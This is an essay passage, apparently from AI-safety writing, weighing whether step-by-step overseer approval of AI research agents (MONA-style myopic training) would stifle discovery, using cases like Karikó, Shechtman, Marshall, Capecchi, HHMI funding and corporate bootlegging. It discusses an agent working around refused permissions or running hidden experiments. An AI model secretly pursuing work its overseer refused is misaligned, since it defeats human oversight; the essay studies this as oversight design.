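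But KEKADA received a great deal in advance. The user gives it the first surprising result, so it does not have to find a subject. The user also supplies the results of the experiments it requests. It starts with knowledge of the substances' chemistry, including which ones belong to the same class, and with three candidate reactions that earlier biochemists had proposed. One of its rules, which compares how fast two substances turn into a third, fits only the metabolic biochemistry of the early 1900s. Kulkarni and Simon also extracted the rules from records of how scientists had behaved. KEKADA therefore shows that explicit rules can lead to a discovery like Krebs's, but not that anyone in 1931 would have chosen these rules over others that looked equally sensible.

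The Automated Mathematician, an older program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to discover mathematical concepts, had a similar weakness. According to Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, it rediscovered prime numbers, but many of the concepts it found were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. Kulkarni and Simon acknowledge that KEKADA in its present form would not be a good experimental scientist, since real scientists used strategies it lacked.

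KEKADA also differs from Krebs in that it drops its earlier goals as soon as something unexpected turns up. Krebs first noticed the odd behaviour of glutamic acid in Freiburg, which he left in 1933, but did not pursue it until autumn 1934. An overseer who required every step to serve the current project would often overrule KEKADA. If the overseer had instead applied KEKADA's rules to Krebs, they would have pressed him to study glutamic acid sooner.

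### How often results surprise

KEKADA's rule of setting other work aside for each surprise is practical only if surprises are fairly rare or nearly always real. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing molecular biology laboratories, recording their regular meetings and interviewing the scientists. Roughly half of the results he tracked were unexpected. At that rate, a laboratory that followed the rule would finish very little.

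When a result looked odd, the scientists usually blamed the method first. They suspected a wrong temperature or a contaminated sample, and they repeated the experiment or changed the procedure. If the result persisted, they looked for a new explanation, often by comparison with a related gene or organism. Colleagues at the meetings made a difference, because a researcher who wanted to dismiss an awkward result had to defend that view to people with no stake in the original hypothesis.

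Scientists' habits of blaming the method for a surprising result and repeating the experiment suit step-by-step approval fairly well. Surprises came up constantly during planned work, and the easiest response was to run the experiment again, which almost any overseer would approve. An overseer also has better grounds for allowing a new line of explanation after the third repeat than after the first. Blaming the method delays the recognition of a real anomaly but does not prevent it, as long as the overseer keeps approving repeats. The danger is that the overseer will declare the result a technical fault and close the matter.

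### Which surprises need a new permission

Following a surprise may mean changing the plan, and some changes are harder to get approved than others. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) helps distinguish them. Yaqub gathered 118 examples that people had called serendipitous, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton. He sorted them into four types by what the researchers were looking for and what they found, and named the types after Merton and three other writers. He did not ask about approval, but the last column shows what an overseer would have to allow for each type.

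| Type | The search | The outcome | Example | What an overseer must allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | For something in particular | Solves a different problem | Buchner, extracting proteins from bacteria, finds in 1897 that yeast extract without whole cells ferments sugar | A change of subject |
| Mertonian | For something in particular | Solves that problem by an unexpected route | Goodyear, after years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, lets rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove | A new method for the same goal |
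| Bushian | For nothing in particular, or not research at all | Solves an existing problem | A patient taking a new drug for hives in 1947 mentions that the journey no longer makes her sick | Work without a target, then a change of subject |
| Stephanian | For nothing in particular | Answers a question that nobody has asked yet | Benedictus drops a coated flask in 1903, which later leads him to safety glass | Nothing at first, then a project based on an old curiosity |

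None of the surprises in these examples depended on anyone's foresight. Buchner had a respectable reason to make extracts, and the flask was dropped by accident. Requiring approval affects what happens after the surprise. Ornithine was a Mertonian surprise because it helped explain urea, which Krebs was already studying, so following it up required no change of aim. The stained tube in the enzyme laboratory was Walpolian because it had nothing to do with heat.

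A Stephanian surprise is the hardest for myopic training to use. Its value appears only when someone remembers it years later in connection with a different problem, so the training gives an agent no incentive to keep it in mind. An overseer could still reward it for writing odd observations down. An automated laboratory with strict approval of every action would also have fewer accidents, and Goodyear's and Daguerre's discoveries depended on accidents. (According to Yaqub, Louis Daguerre found a way to develop photographs after mercury fumes from a spilled jar reached a plate he had put away in a cupboard.)

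### Three lines of work that others refused

The critics' best historical evidence is work that experts turned down before it won a Nobel Prize. In the three cases below, it matters exactly what the experts turned down.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, wanted to use messenger RNA as a medicine. This molecule carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, so a synthetic version could make a patient's cells produce a protein chosen by the doctor. From about 1990, while at the University of Pennsylvania, she applied for grants, and reviewers repeatedly turned her down. The usual objections were sound, because messenger RNA breaks down quickly and is hard to get into cells, and the synthetic kind provoked inflammation. In 1995 the university demoted her.

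She carried on in the laboratories of colleagues who could offer money or a position. From the late 1990s she worked with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who had his own funding and wanted to develop vaccines. They noticed that synthetic messenger RNA activated immune cells while RNA from mammalian cells did not. Mammalian RNA contains many chemical modifications, and in 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that building such modifications into synthetic RNA largely removed the reaction. The paper attracted little attention at first. General opinion changed in 2020, when two vaccines made with modified messenger RNA prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic COVID-19 cases in large trials.

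The reviewers refused a whole programme because of one obstacle. Comparing natural with synthetic RNA was an inexpensive way to attack that obstacle, and almost any overseer would have approved the comparison on its own. It happened only because Karikó had somewhere else to go after the programme lost its support. An agent that had learned from her reviewers' scores would have stopped proposing messenger RNA research long before 2005.

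In April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, found that a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese scattered electrons into a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Textbooks ruled this out, because they defined a crystal as a repeating arrangement of atoms, and no repeating arrangement has that symmetry. Colleagues told him he was looking at twins, ordinary crystals that had grown together at an angle, but he had checked for twins and found none. By his own account, the head of his research group handed him a crystallography textbook and later asked him to leave the group.

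Shechtman's observation belonged to an approved project and needed no extra resources. His colleagues refused to take it seriously, and in 1984 a physics journal rejected the paper he and Ilan Blech had written about it. In Laudan's terms, they judged whether to accept the claim when they needed to decide whether to pursue it. A crystallographer in 1982 could reasonably have thought twinned crystals a much more likely explanation and still have agreed to another week at the microscope.

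A second paper, with John Cahn and Denis Gratias, appeared in a leading physics journal late in 1984. Other laboratories then found similar patterns in their own old records, which they had attributed to twinned crystals. By 1987 researchers had grown specimens large enough to examine with X-rays, which convinced most crystallographers, and in 1992 their international union changed the definition of a crystal. The old records complicate the critics' case because those scientists needed nobody's permission to follow up the pattern. They discarded it because they had learned the same rule as Shechtman's sceptics, so removing the overseer would not have helped them.

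The third case began during routine hospital work in 1979, when Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Most doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there, and dismissed such sightings as contamination. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined Warren in 1981, and they began a study of 100 patients. Their first thirty or so attempts to grow the bacterium failed because the laboratory threw the cultures away after two days. Over Easter 1982, one set stayed in the incubator for about five days, and colonies appeared. All 13 patients in the study with an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach, carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

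In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting. Doctors thought acid caused ulcers, and drugs that reduced acid healed them. The bacteria might also have colonized the stomach only after something else had damaged it, and a survey of patients could not rule this out. Marshall tried to infect piglets and failed. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacterium and fell ill within days, and a biopsy showed severe inflammation. He had not asked the hospital's ethics committee, and later explained that in this case forgiveness would be easier to get than permission.

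Marshall's experiment is one of the clearest historical examples of someone taking a step without approval because he expected an overseer to refuse it. But it showed only that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, and Marshall did not develop an ulcer. Clinical trials changed medical practice. In one that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21 per cent of the patients who were free of the bacterium after treatment and in 84 per cent of those who still had it. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. An ethics committee could have approved such trials without Marshall's experiment, though the experiment probably brought the idea attention sooner.

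In all three cases, the decisive observations came from small, ordinary pieces of work, while the refusals concerned larger things: a programme, a place in a research group, and a hearing at a conference. The work survived because the researchers had other people to turn to. Karikó found colleagues with their own funding, Shechtman found a co-author after returning home to Israel, and Marshall presented his results at a meeting of microbiologists in Brussels. An AI agent that answers to one overseer has no such alternatives unless its designers provide them.

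### Tidied stories and missing failures

Famous discoveries are a biased sample, and people often embellish the stories about them. Krebs's 1937 paper on the citric acid cycle is a stock example of a journal failing to see the value of a breakthrough. According to Holmes, nobody had judged the work unpromising; the editor of *Nature* told Krebs that a backlog would delay publication, and Krebs, impatient, sent a longer version to a less prestigious journal that he knew would publish it quickly.

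Yaqub presents Salvarsan, the first effective drug for syphilis, as Paul Ehrlich's 606th preparation, the result of an extraordinary commitment to one idea through 605 earlier ones. If that is right, step-by-step approval looks unworkable, because few overseers would have agreed to the 400th attempt. Other accounts explain the number as the sixth compound in the sixth group that Ehrlich's laboratory tested, which implies a much more orderly search. Merton, whose papers Yaqub used, thought that many short anecdotes of serendipity were exaggerated, understated or legends. He wrote himself reminders to check them, and mostly failed to satisfy himself that they were true. Yaqub needed only plausible examples for his classification, so his collection cannot show how often discoveries happen in each way.

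Accounts of resistance can also be misleading. Kimball Atwood, an American physician, has argued that doctors were reasonably sceptical of Marshall's claims until there was good evidence and then changed their minds fairly quickly, although the story is usually told as one of a profession that refused to listen. Ten years passed between Marshall and Warren's main paper in 1984 and the antibiotic recommendation of 1994, and much of that time was spent on trials that took a year or more.

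Hindsight also makes rival ideas look less reasonable than they were. After Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it, which would hide the effect of that motion. Djajadikerta points out that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known data about equally well. J. J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge studded with electrons was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but it was soon shown to be wrong. A competent overseer would have approved work on both Lorentz's theory and Thomson's model, and would have been right to.

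Researchers who defied advice and turned out to be wrong are even harder to find. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended the twinning explanation of Shechtman's crystals until he died in 1994, long after most specialists had abandoned it. By then he was the dissenter, and he was wrong. People remember his error because he was already famous. Most researchers who persist with a bad idea against advice leave behind only a few unread papers.

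Suppose, for illustration, that overseers refuse 1,000 unusual proposals, 10 of which would have led to discoveries. Three of the ten researchers behind those proposals persist anyway and become famous. Anyone who reads their biographies will conclude that overseers refuse the best ideas, although 99 per cent of the refusals were correct. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals were good and that again only three researchers persisted. The biographies would be identical, but the refusals would have prevented 97 discoveries instead of 7.

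The number of celebrated rebels therefore does not show how well overseers judge odd proposals. Successes that went through approval are flawed evidence for the defenders for the same reason. Krebs's steps look approvable partly because Holmes, Kulkarni and Simon chose to study a path that worked, and nobody has reconstructed in the same detail the many approved projects of 1931 that led nowhere. Telling good judges from bad ones would take a list of everything a group of overseers turned down and a record of what became of each proposal.

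## What human laboratories approve and what they leave free

The reviewers who turned down Karikó were judging years of future work, while the colleagues who doubted Shechtman were disputing one pattern he had already seen. Approving a three-year programme leaves much more to the researcher than approving the next experiment. The defenders' argument that laboratories already work by step-by-step approval therefore depends heavily on the size of the approved step and on what rewards or punishes the scientist afterwards.

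### Who has to say yes

The bodies that can allow or stop academic research review very different amounts of it at a time. Funders approve the largest steps. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the biggest public funder of biomedical research, and its most common grant for projects of scientists' own design typically lasts three to five years. Applicants must plan experiments far ahead, and a panel of scientists takes at least three months to review the plan. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes these panels as notoriously risk-averse and often insistent on extensive preliminary evidence.

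Ethics committees review studies one at a time, mainly for harm. They also consider a study's value, because a pointless trial can't justify any risk to a patient, but they don't rank studies against each other. Safety reviewers give scientific value even less weight. They may approve a type of work once, such as handling a dangerous microbe, and let the laboratory decide which experiments to do with it. Committees that allocate time on a telescope or particle beam do judge how promising each proposal is, because demand exceeds the time available.

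| Who judges | Usual size of the step | What the judge mainly asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Grant panel | A project of several years | Promise, and the applicant's record |
| Ethics committee | One study in people or animals | Harm, weighed against the study's value |
| Safety reviewer | A kind of material or procedure | Harm |
| Telescope or beam-time committee | One set of observations | Promise for the time used |
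| Group meeting | Recent results and the next few experiments | Whether the results are sound and what to try next |
| Supervisor | Anything from an afternoon's work to a thesis | Promise and cost |

Few of these judges would have reviewed the enzyme laboratory's work. The odd batch was unexpected, so no grant panel could have considered any of the six steps. The work involved no patients or animals, and an ordinary safety clearance would have covered all of it. Someone might have had to book the electron microscope. Only the head of the laboratory would have judged whether freezing and thawing the enzyme was promising, and a technician with a spare sample might have tried it without asking her.

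The critics' argument applies only to reviewers who judge whether a step is promising. A reviewer who looks only for harm has no reason to object to a step because it is odd, but will block a discovery if a necessary step seems dangerous. Marshall expected that kind of objection when he drank the bacteria. In MONA, a single approval score covers both promise and harm, so a harmless experiment that the overseer thinks is silly can score as low as a promising one that she thinks is dangerous.

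Funders that judge whether research is promising also leave many of its steps to the researchers. Investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, typically lead groups of 10 to 25 people, and their first appointment usually lasts five years. If each person did one experiment a week for 50 weeks a year, the group would complete between 2,500 and 6,250 experiments before the institute decided whether to renew the appointment.

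Like laboratories, AI oversight schemes can involve infrequent checking. In the scheme Byrnes describes, the overseer examines only a small fraction of the AI's proposals, and training on those judgments shapes all the others. But each judgment concerns a single proposal, such as sending an email, while a renewal committee gives one verdict on thousands of steps, after it can see what they produced.

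### The project that reviewers wanted dropped

Azoulay and colleagues open with a case in which the size of the approved step probably decided the outcome. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the first two, which built on his earlier work. They unanimously opposed the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence in the cell's DNA. The NIH funded the grant anyway but strongly recommended that Capecchi drop the third project.

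He put nearly all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work, and the reviewers of his renewal application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques used to make mice that lack a chosen gene.

If the panel had judged each project separately, it would have refused the gene-targeting project. Because it approved the application as a whole, Capecchi could use the money for the two respectable projects to pay for the third. By his own account, though, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't obtained strong data in time. An agent trained on the panel's marks would have given up gene targeting in 1980, just as one trained by Karikó's reviewers would have given up messenger RNA.

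Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that such a heroic story may be atypical, and asked whether scientists in general explore more when their funder gives them more freedom.

### Five years before the first review

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute selects "people, not projects". Its investigators can change direction when a line of work fails, and their first review is lenient. For a review, each investigator submits five papers and a short plan for the next five years, then defends the work before a panel of eminent scientists. Investigators who lose their appointment receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. NIH grants in the same fields were usually shorter, paid for specified projects, and were harder to renew after a failure.

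The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were fairly small, one-off grants, so the winners still had to get most of their funding elsewhere, mainly from the NIH.

The investigators already had better records. Before their appointments they had each published about eight papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations, compared with fewer than four for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, $p$, from earlier papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and a few other facts. They left out four investigators whose records were too outstanding to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. In the comparison, each remaining prize winner counted in proportion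 to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A prize winner who had a 50 per cent chance of appointment counted as one person, and one with a 10 per cent chance counted as a ninth of a person. This weighting made the prize winners resemble the investigators as they were before appointment. The researchers then compared how much each group's output had changed.

By their preferred estimate, appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, the number among the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is uncertain, since its standard error is compatible with anything from about 23 to 215 per cent. A simpler comparison of the same scientists before and after appointment gives 44 per cent.

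Investigators also failed more often, publishing 35 per cent more papers that ranked below the least-cited paper of their earlier careers. This is some evidence that the institute does more than pick brilliant people and take credit for their work, since brilliance alone would probably not produce more failures. The investigators' research also moved towards newer topics and overlapped less with their earlier work.

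The two groups published at much the same rate for about three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged them on results after three years would have seen no benefit. How much the investigators had published also made little difference at the institute's first renewal review, which ended 15.5 per cent of appointments. At the second review, which ended 28 per cent of those that remained, investigators with more papers, especially very highly cited ones, were more likely to stay.

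The study has several limits:

- Appointment was not random. Universities nominate candidates and a jury chooses among them, and the jury may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new.
- Investigators had more money. Per dollar of funding, they published no more papers than scientists with NIH grants.
- The institute gives its investigators money, time, freedom and expert criticism all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.
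- Citations measure attention, which is only partly a measure of discovery.

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the scheme would be easy to extend beyond an elite, because it takes a lot of eminent reviewers' time. The science blog Nintil raises the same doubt and calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

The study also compares two kinds of approval, because the institute chooses its scientists carefully and reviews them thoroughly. It still supports the view that judging smaller pieces of work more strictly discourages exploration. When Howard Hughes investigators applied for NIH grants, the panels scored their proposals worse than the prize winners' proposals, with averages of 178 and 162 on a scale where 100 is best. Azoulay and colleagues think this fits the view that NIH review discourages exploration, though they note that investigators with other funding may put less effort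 into their applications.

The economic theory behind the study comes from Manso. In his model, a funder best encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. Myopic training fully tolerates early failure, because the agent loses no reward when a well-judged experiment fails, but it never rewards long-term success. In Manso's model, that reward keeps researchers from idling while the funder tolerates their failures, and an overseer who grades every step can prevent idling without it. But rewarding long-term success also gives researchers a reason to try something their judges think hopeless, and the overseer has no substitute for that.

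### Work that nobody approved

Companies usually supervise research more closely than universities do. *Going Underground* describes a large multinational technology firm, which it calls Neptune, that required its scientists to register early ideas as projects and to declare in formal work plans how they spent their time. Managers audited the plans. Like most companies, Neptune left its scientists largely free to choose how to reach a goal but not which goals to pursue.

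Some of them chose their own anyway. Researchers call this bootlegging, which means working without official support, often out of senior managers' sight, on ideas meant to benefit the company. One product developer told the interviewers it was a mistake to ask managers about working on something new, "because they all say no". The developer preferred to mention an idea only after becoming convinced it was worth pursuing.

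Another technologist described an idea that managers had dismissed, saying that it had been tried years earlier and that consumers would hate it. The technologist and a colleague made the product by hand and gave it to some neighbors. When the managers objected again, the pair replied that nine of the ten people who had tried it thought it was fantastic. Nobody had approved the test, which was meant to help get approval later. The postdoctoral researcher who collects the freezer logs before her meeting does something similar.

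In an anonymous survey in 2010, the researchers asked all 600 of Neptune's senior scientists and engineers about their unofficial work, and 238 gave complete answers. On average they recalled spending 14 per cent of their time on it three years earlier. The researchers measured performance by the rating that a committee of managers gives each person every year for contributions that create value for the company. This rating determines pay and promotion, and about a quarter of the sample had the top one. People who had spent 23 per cent of their time on unofficial work had a 17 per cent higher probability of a top rating than those who had spent 14 per cent, after allowing for earlier ratings, seniority, motivation and other differences.

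The benefit appeared in units with many top-rated researchers and in units where colleagues also bootlegged, and disappeared where such colleagues were rare. Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter selection of early-stage ideas. Scientists who increased their unofficial work over this period were less likely to get a top rating, perhaps because they drifted away from what the company wanted and found fewer colleagues willing to help.

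Successful people may have more freedom to bootleg. The researchers tested for this and found that earlier bootlegging predicted later ratings, but earlier ratings did not predict later bootlegging. This makes the simplest kind of reverse causation less likely, though an unmeasured quality such as energy could still explain both. The evidence comes from one firm and relies on people's memories of how they spent their time three years before. The survey's other measure, a set of questions about current pet projects, correlated with the remembered time at only 0.11. Managers also give high ratings for useful products, which seldom need a new concept.

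*Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging and Consequences for the Newness of the Innovation* reports a similar association across companies. Those whose employees are more inclined to bootleg tend to have more novel products, and employees are less inclined to bootleg where senior managers involve themselves in innovation. Mainemelis (2010), in *Stealing Fire*, studies the extreme case of employees who keep working on an idea after a manager has told them to stop, which he calls creative deviance.

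These findings weaken the claim that laboratories run on approved plans. At Neptune, senior scientists spent about a seventh of their time on work outside the plans, and the people who did more of it tended to do better. But for AI safety, this is an uncomfortable practice to imitate, because step-by-step approval is meant to prevent an agent from secretly pursuing work its overseer has refused, even if the agent means well.

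Some companies openly allow free time. 3M lets staff spend 15 per cent of their time on their own projects and Google 20 per cent, and *Going Underground* repeats Google's claim that half of its innovations began this way. The overseer approves a number of hours, and the researcher decides how to use them. This resembles the laboratory in the six-choice example that let its agent ignore the overseer at one step in ten. An AI agent could still take harmful steps in its free hours, so a laboratory would probably keep a safety reviewer for them.

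### Plans that journals accept in advance

Journals usually judge research after it is finished, but since 2013 some have offered to judge the plan instead. Under this format, called Registered Reports, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that if reviewers think the study can answer a coherent and interesting question, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. More than 300 journals now offer the format. It is probably the closest thing in ordinary science to foresight approval.

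In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They checked the first hypothesis in each paper and found it supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. If the ordinary papers were a fair record, psychologists' hypotheses would almost always be right. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that Registered Reports reduce selective publication and false positive results.

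Other comparisons find smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites one in which 64 per cent of hypotheses were supported in studies with a registered plan, against 79 per cent in other studies, and another in which the figures were 48 and 66 per cent. In both, the studies with a registered plan included some whose plans no journal had reviewed, as well as Registered Reports. Registered Reports and other papers may also test different kinds of hypothesis, because researchers who suspect that an effect doesn't exist have a particular reason to choose a format that will publish a negative result.

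The gap illustrates a drawback of outcome feedback in human science. A journal that prefers positive results gives researchers a reason to leave out failures or to try different analyses until one gives a positive result. Accepting the plan in advance removes that reason, much as MONA removes the incentive to recalibrate the heating block. The gap also shows that reviewers will approve studies that often fail to support their hypotheses, although these reviewers were not rationing money.

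Approving plans in advance does not seem to make individual studies less novel or creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This evidence is preliminary because it covers only 29 Registered Reports, and few of the papers in either group were probably breakthroughs.

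A Registered Report also covers only one study. Researchers can make minor changes if the editor agrees, and can add exploratory analyses at the end, but a different study needs a new plan. Krebs and Henseleit could have registered a plan to add a list of substances to liver slices and measure the urea, but they would have needed a new one for the experiments that followed the ornithine result. The enzyme laboratory would have needed a new plan after almost every step, because each result changed what was worth doing next. Registered Reports show that judging a study before its result can work well, but they provide little evidence about long chains of studies that build on one another.

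### The meeting next week

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes says the proposal is unlike managing people and calls it "much weirder than that". He thinks an employee could probably carry out a project while making every step clear to the boss, though it would be annoying. But even an indifferent employee has a performance review within a few months. The AI, which Byrnes compared to someone writing emails just before the end of the world, would choose each step as if no review would ever come.

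Working scientists fit his description of employees. Capecchi knew his funding depended on results four years later, Howard Hughes investigators know their second review will be stricter than the first, and Neptune's technologists know a committee will rate them each year on what their work achieved. Publication and prizes also reward outcomes. None of these scientists chooses an experiment only for how it will look to a supervisor beforehand.

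Some human arrangements come close to judging a single piece of work only in advance. Once a journal has accepted a Registered Report, the result can't affect whether the paper appears. A grant panel also commits its money before it sees any findings. But in both cases, a surprising result will still help the researchers get their next job or grant. Byrnes is therefore right that no human institution relies on advance judgement alone, though parts of science rely on it heavily.

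His objection applies much less to requiring permission than to training on approval. An AI agent that has learned from outcomes and needs consent for each step is in roughly the position of Neptune's technologists, who had to get permission and wanted rewards for their results. Many of them worked around the permission requirement, and such an agent would have similar reasons to run a hidden experiment, whereas MONA training would not give it those reasons.

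Outcomes also affect who stays in science. The Howard Hughes reviews ended some appointments and continued others, and the 73 investigators trained 83 young scientists who won early-career prizes. A laboratory head who rates an AI agent's proposals has usually come through a system like this. She has seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail, and her sense of which proposals are promising comes partly from that experience. An agent trained on her ratings can therefore acquire some of what she learned from outcomes without receiving outcome feedback itself.

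It can't acquire what she never learned. The reviewers who advised Capecchi against gene targeting in 1980 were also scientists who had seen how research turns out, and they all underestimated the project.

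## How well experts pick out promising research

The panel that misjudged Capecchi's gene-targeting project may have judged hundreds of other projects well. Finding out requires records of many judgements and their outcomes, and the NIH has kept some. Its review panels rank each application against the others they see that year. This ranking gives the application a percentile score from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

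### What a grant score predicts

In 2015 two economists published an analysis of 137,215 project grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and institution. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten points) produced 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations, and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their year.

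So the reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show, and they were best at identifying those most likely to succeed. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that judges regularly give their lowest scores to the most important work.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a bleaker conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When one grant is picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of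 zero, 334 produced no citations.

A rough calculation shows that the two results conflict much less than they seem to. The average grant in the full set earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Without adjusting for field or applicant, grants with scores one standard deviation worse earned 18.6 per cent fewer citations on average, or about 54. That is a little under a tenth of 574, and squaring the ratio gives the share of the variation that the score explains, which is again about 1 per cent. The economists measured how much more a better-scored grant produces on average, while Fang and colleagues measured how reliably the score separates one grant from another. A small average advantage helps a funder that makes thousands of awards, but it is nearly useless to someone choosing between two good proposals.

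The choice of grants also affects the results, since dropping those with weaker scores removes the easiest comparisons. Fang and colleagues add that part of the correlation may be spurious, because citations per paper doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition pushed the scores of funded grants towards zero. That objection doesn't affect the economists' main estimates, which compare grants from the same year.

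Neither analysis covers applications that the NIH rejected. The economists thought it unlikely that panels systematically reject excellent proposals, because better scores went with more highly cited work across the scale. But among the roughly 1 per cent of grants with scores worse than 50, which NIH officials had funded out of turn, worse scores went with more citations. The officials had hand-picked these grants, so the grants aren't representative of rejected applications, but panels had clearly given poor scores to some good proposals, and the officials were able to find them.

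Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could pick out the best 20 per cent of applications and choose among those by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery stops reviewers' shared prejudices from affecting the choice among shortlisted proposals, but it doesn't help a proposal that every reviewer keeps off the shortlist.

### The penalty for novelty

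A weak correlation between scores and results could come from scattered misjudgements or from a bias that all reviewers share. Telling these apart requires several reviewers to score the same proposals independently. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) did this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running a real grant competition as an experiment. A US medical school invited ideas for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers gave 142 accomplished faculty members 15 randomly chosen proposals each to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

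To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 standard subject terms from the main medical database. Proposals counted as more novel when a larger share of their pairs of terms had never appeared together in the published literature.

Reviewers marked the most novel proposal 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), after adjusting for topic, the author's record and the reviewer's general severity. The estimate uses 689 marks for proposals from the school's own university, because only those came with full records of their authors. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for nearly all of the penalty. Below that level, a little more novelty raised the mark.

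Reviewers also gave lower marks to proposals close to their own speciality, by about 1.1 points across the whole range, perhaps because experts notice more flaws. So unfamiliarity with a subject doesn't by itself explain why they gave lower marks to combinations that were new to everyone.

The marks were noisy too. Differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation, and differences between reviewers explained another 19 per cent. After removing both, the marks still scattered by about 1.7 points. The usual way to reduce noise is to average the marks of several reviewers. The table uses these figures to illustrate how averaging affects the penalty for novelty, assuming that each reviewer's marks scatter independently by 1.7 points in a bell-shaped curve. One column compares two conventional proposals, one of which deserves a mark one point higher than the other. The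 other column compares a very novel proposal with an equally good conventional one.

| Reviewers per proposal | Chance that the better conventional proposal wins | Chance that the very novel proposal wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 94% | Less than 0.01% |

Adding reviewers makes a panel better at ranking ordinary proposals but leaves novel ones almost no chance. With a single reviewer, a novel proposal sometimes gets through by luck. According to *Choose Your Moments*, funding agencies typically decide by a simple average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas less often get consistently high scores. Boudreau and colleagues warn that combining many opinions has limits when the opinions share a bias. Training an agent on thousands of scores also averages opinions, on a far larger scale.

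An applicant who has bad luck with a noisy panel can apply again, but the panel's random mistake permanently ends a line of research if the applicant gives up. Boudreau and colleagues quote a figure from 1990 that between a third and a half of rejected proposals, and the lines of research behind them, go no further.

The experiment's designers acknowledge that they could assign reviewers at random but couldn't vary a proposal's novelty while holding everything else about it fixed. Very novel proposals may really be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

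### Novel work that pays off late

Whether novel work deserves lower marks depends on how it turns out. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles from 2001 for 15 years. For each article, they counted the pairs of cited journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. They found no new pair in 89 per cent of the articles, and called the top 1 per cent in each subject by this count highly novel.

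Over the 15 years, highly novel articles received on average 16 per cent more citations than articles with no new pairs, after adjusting for field, number of authors and number of references. Their odds of reaching the most-cited 1 per cent of their subject were 57 per cent higher. Their odds of landing in the least-cited tenth, rather than the middle 80 per cent, were also higher, by 15 per cent.

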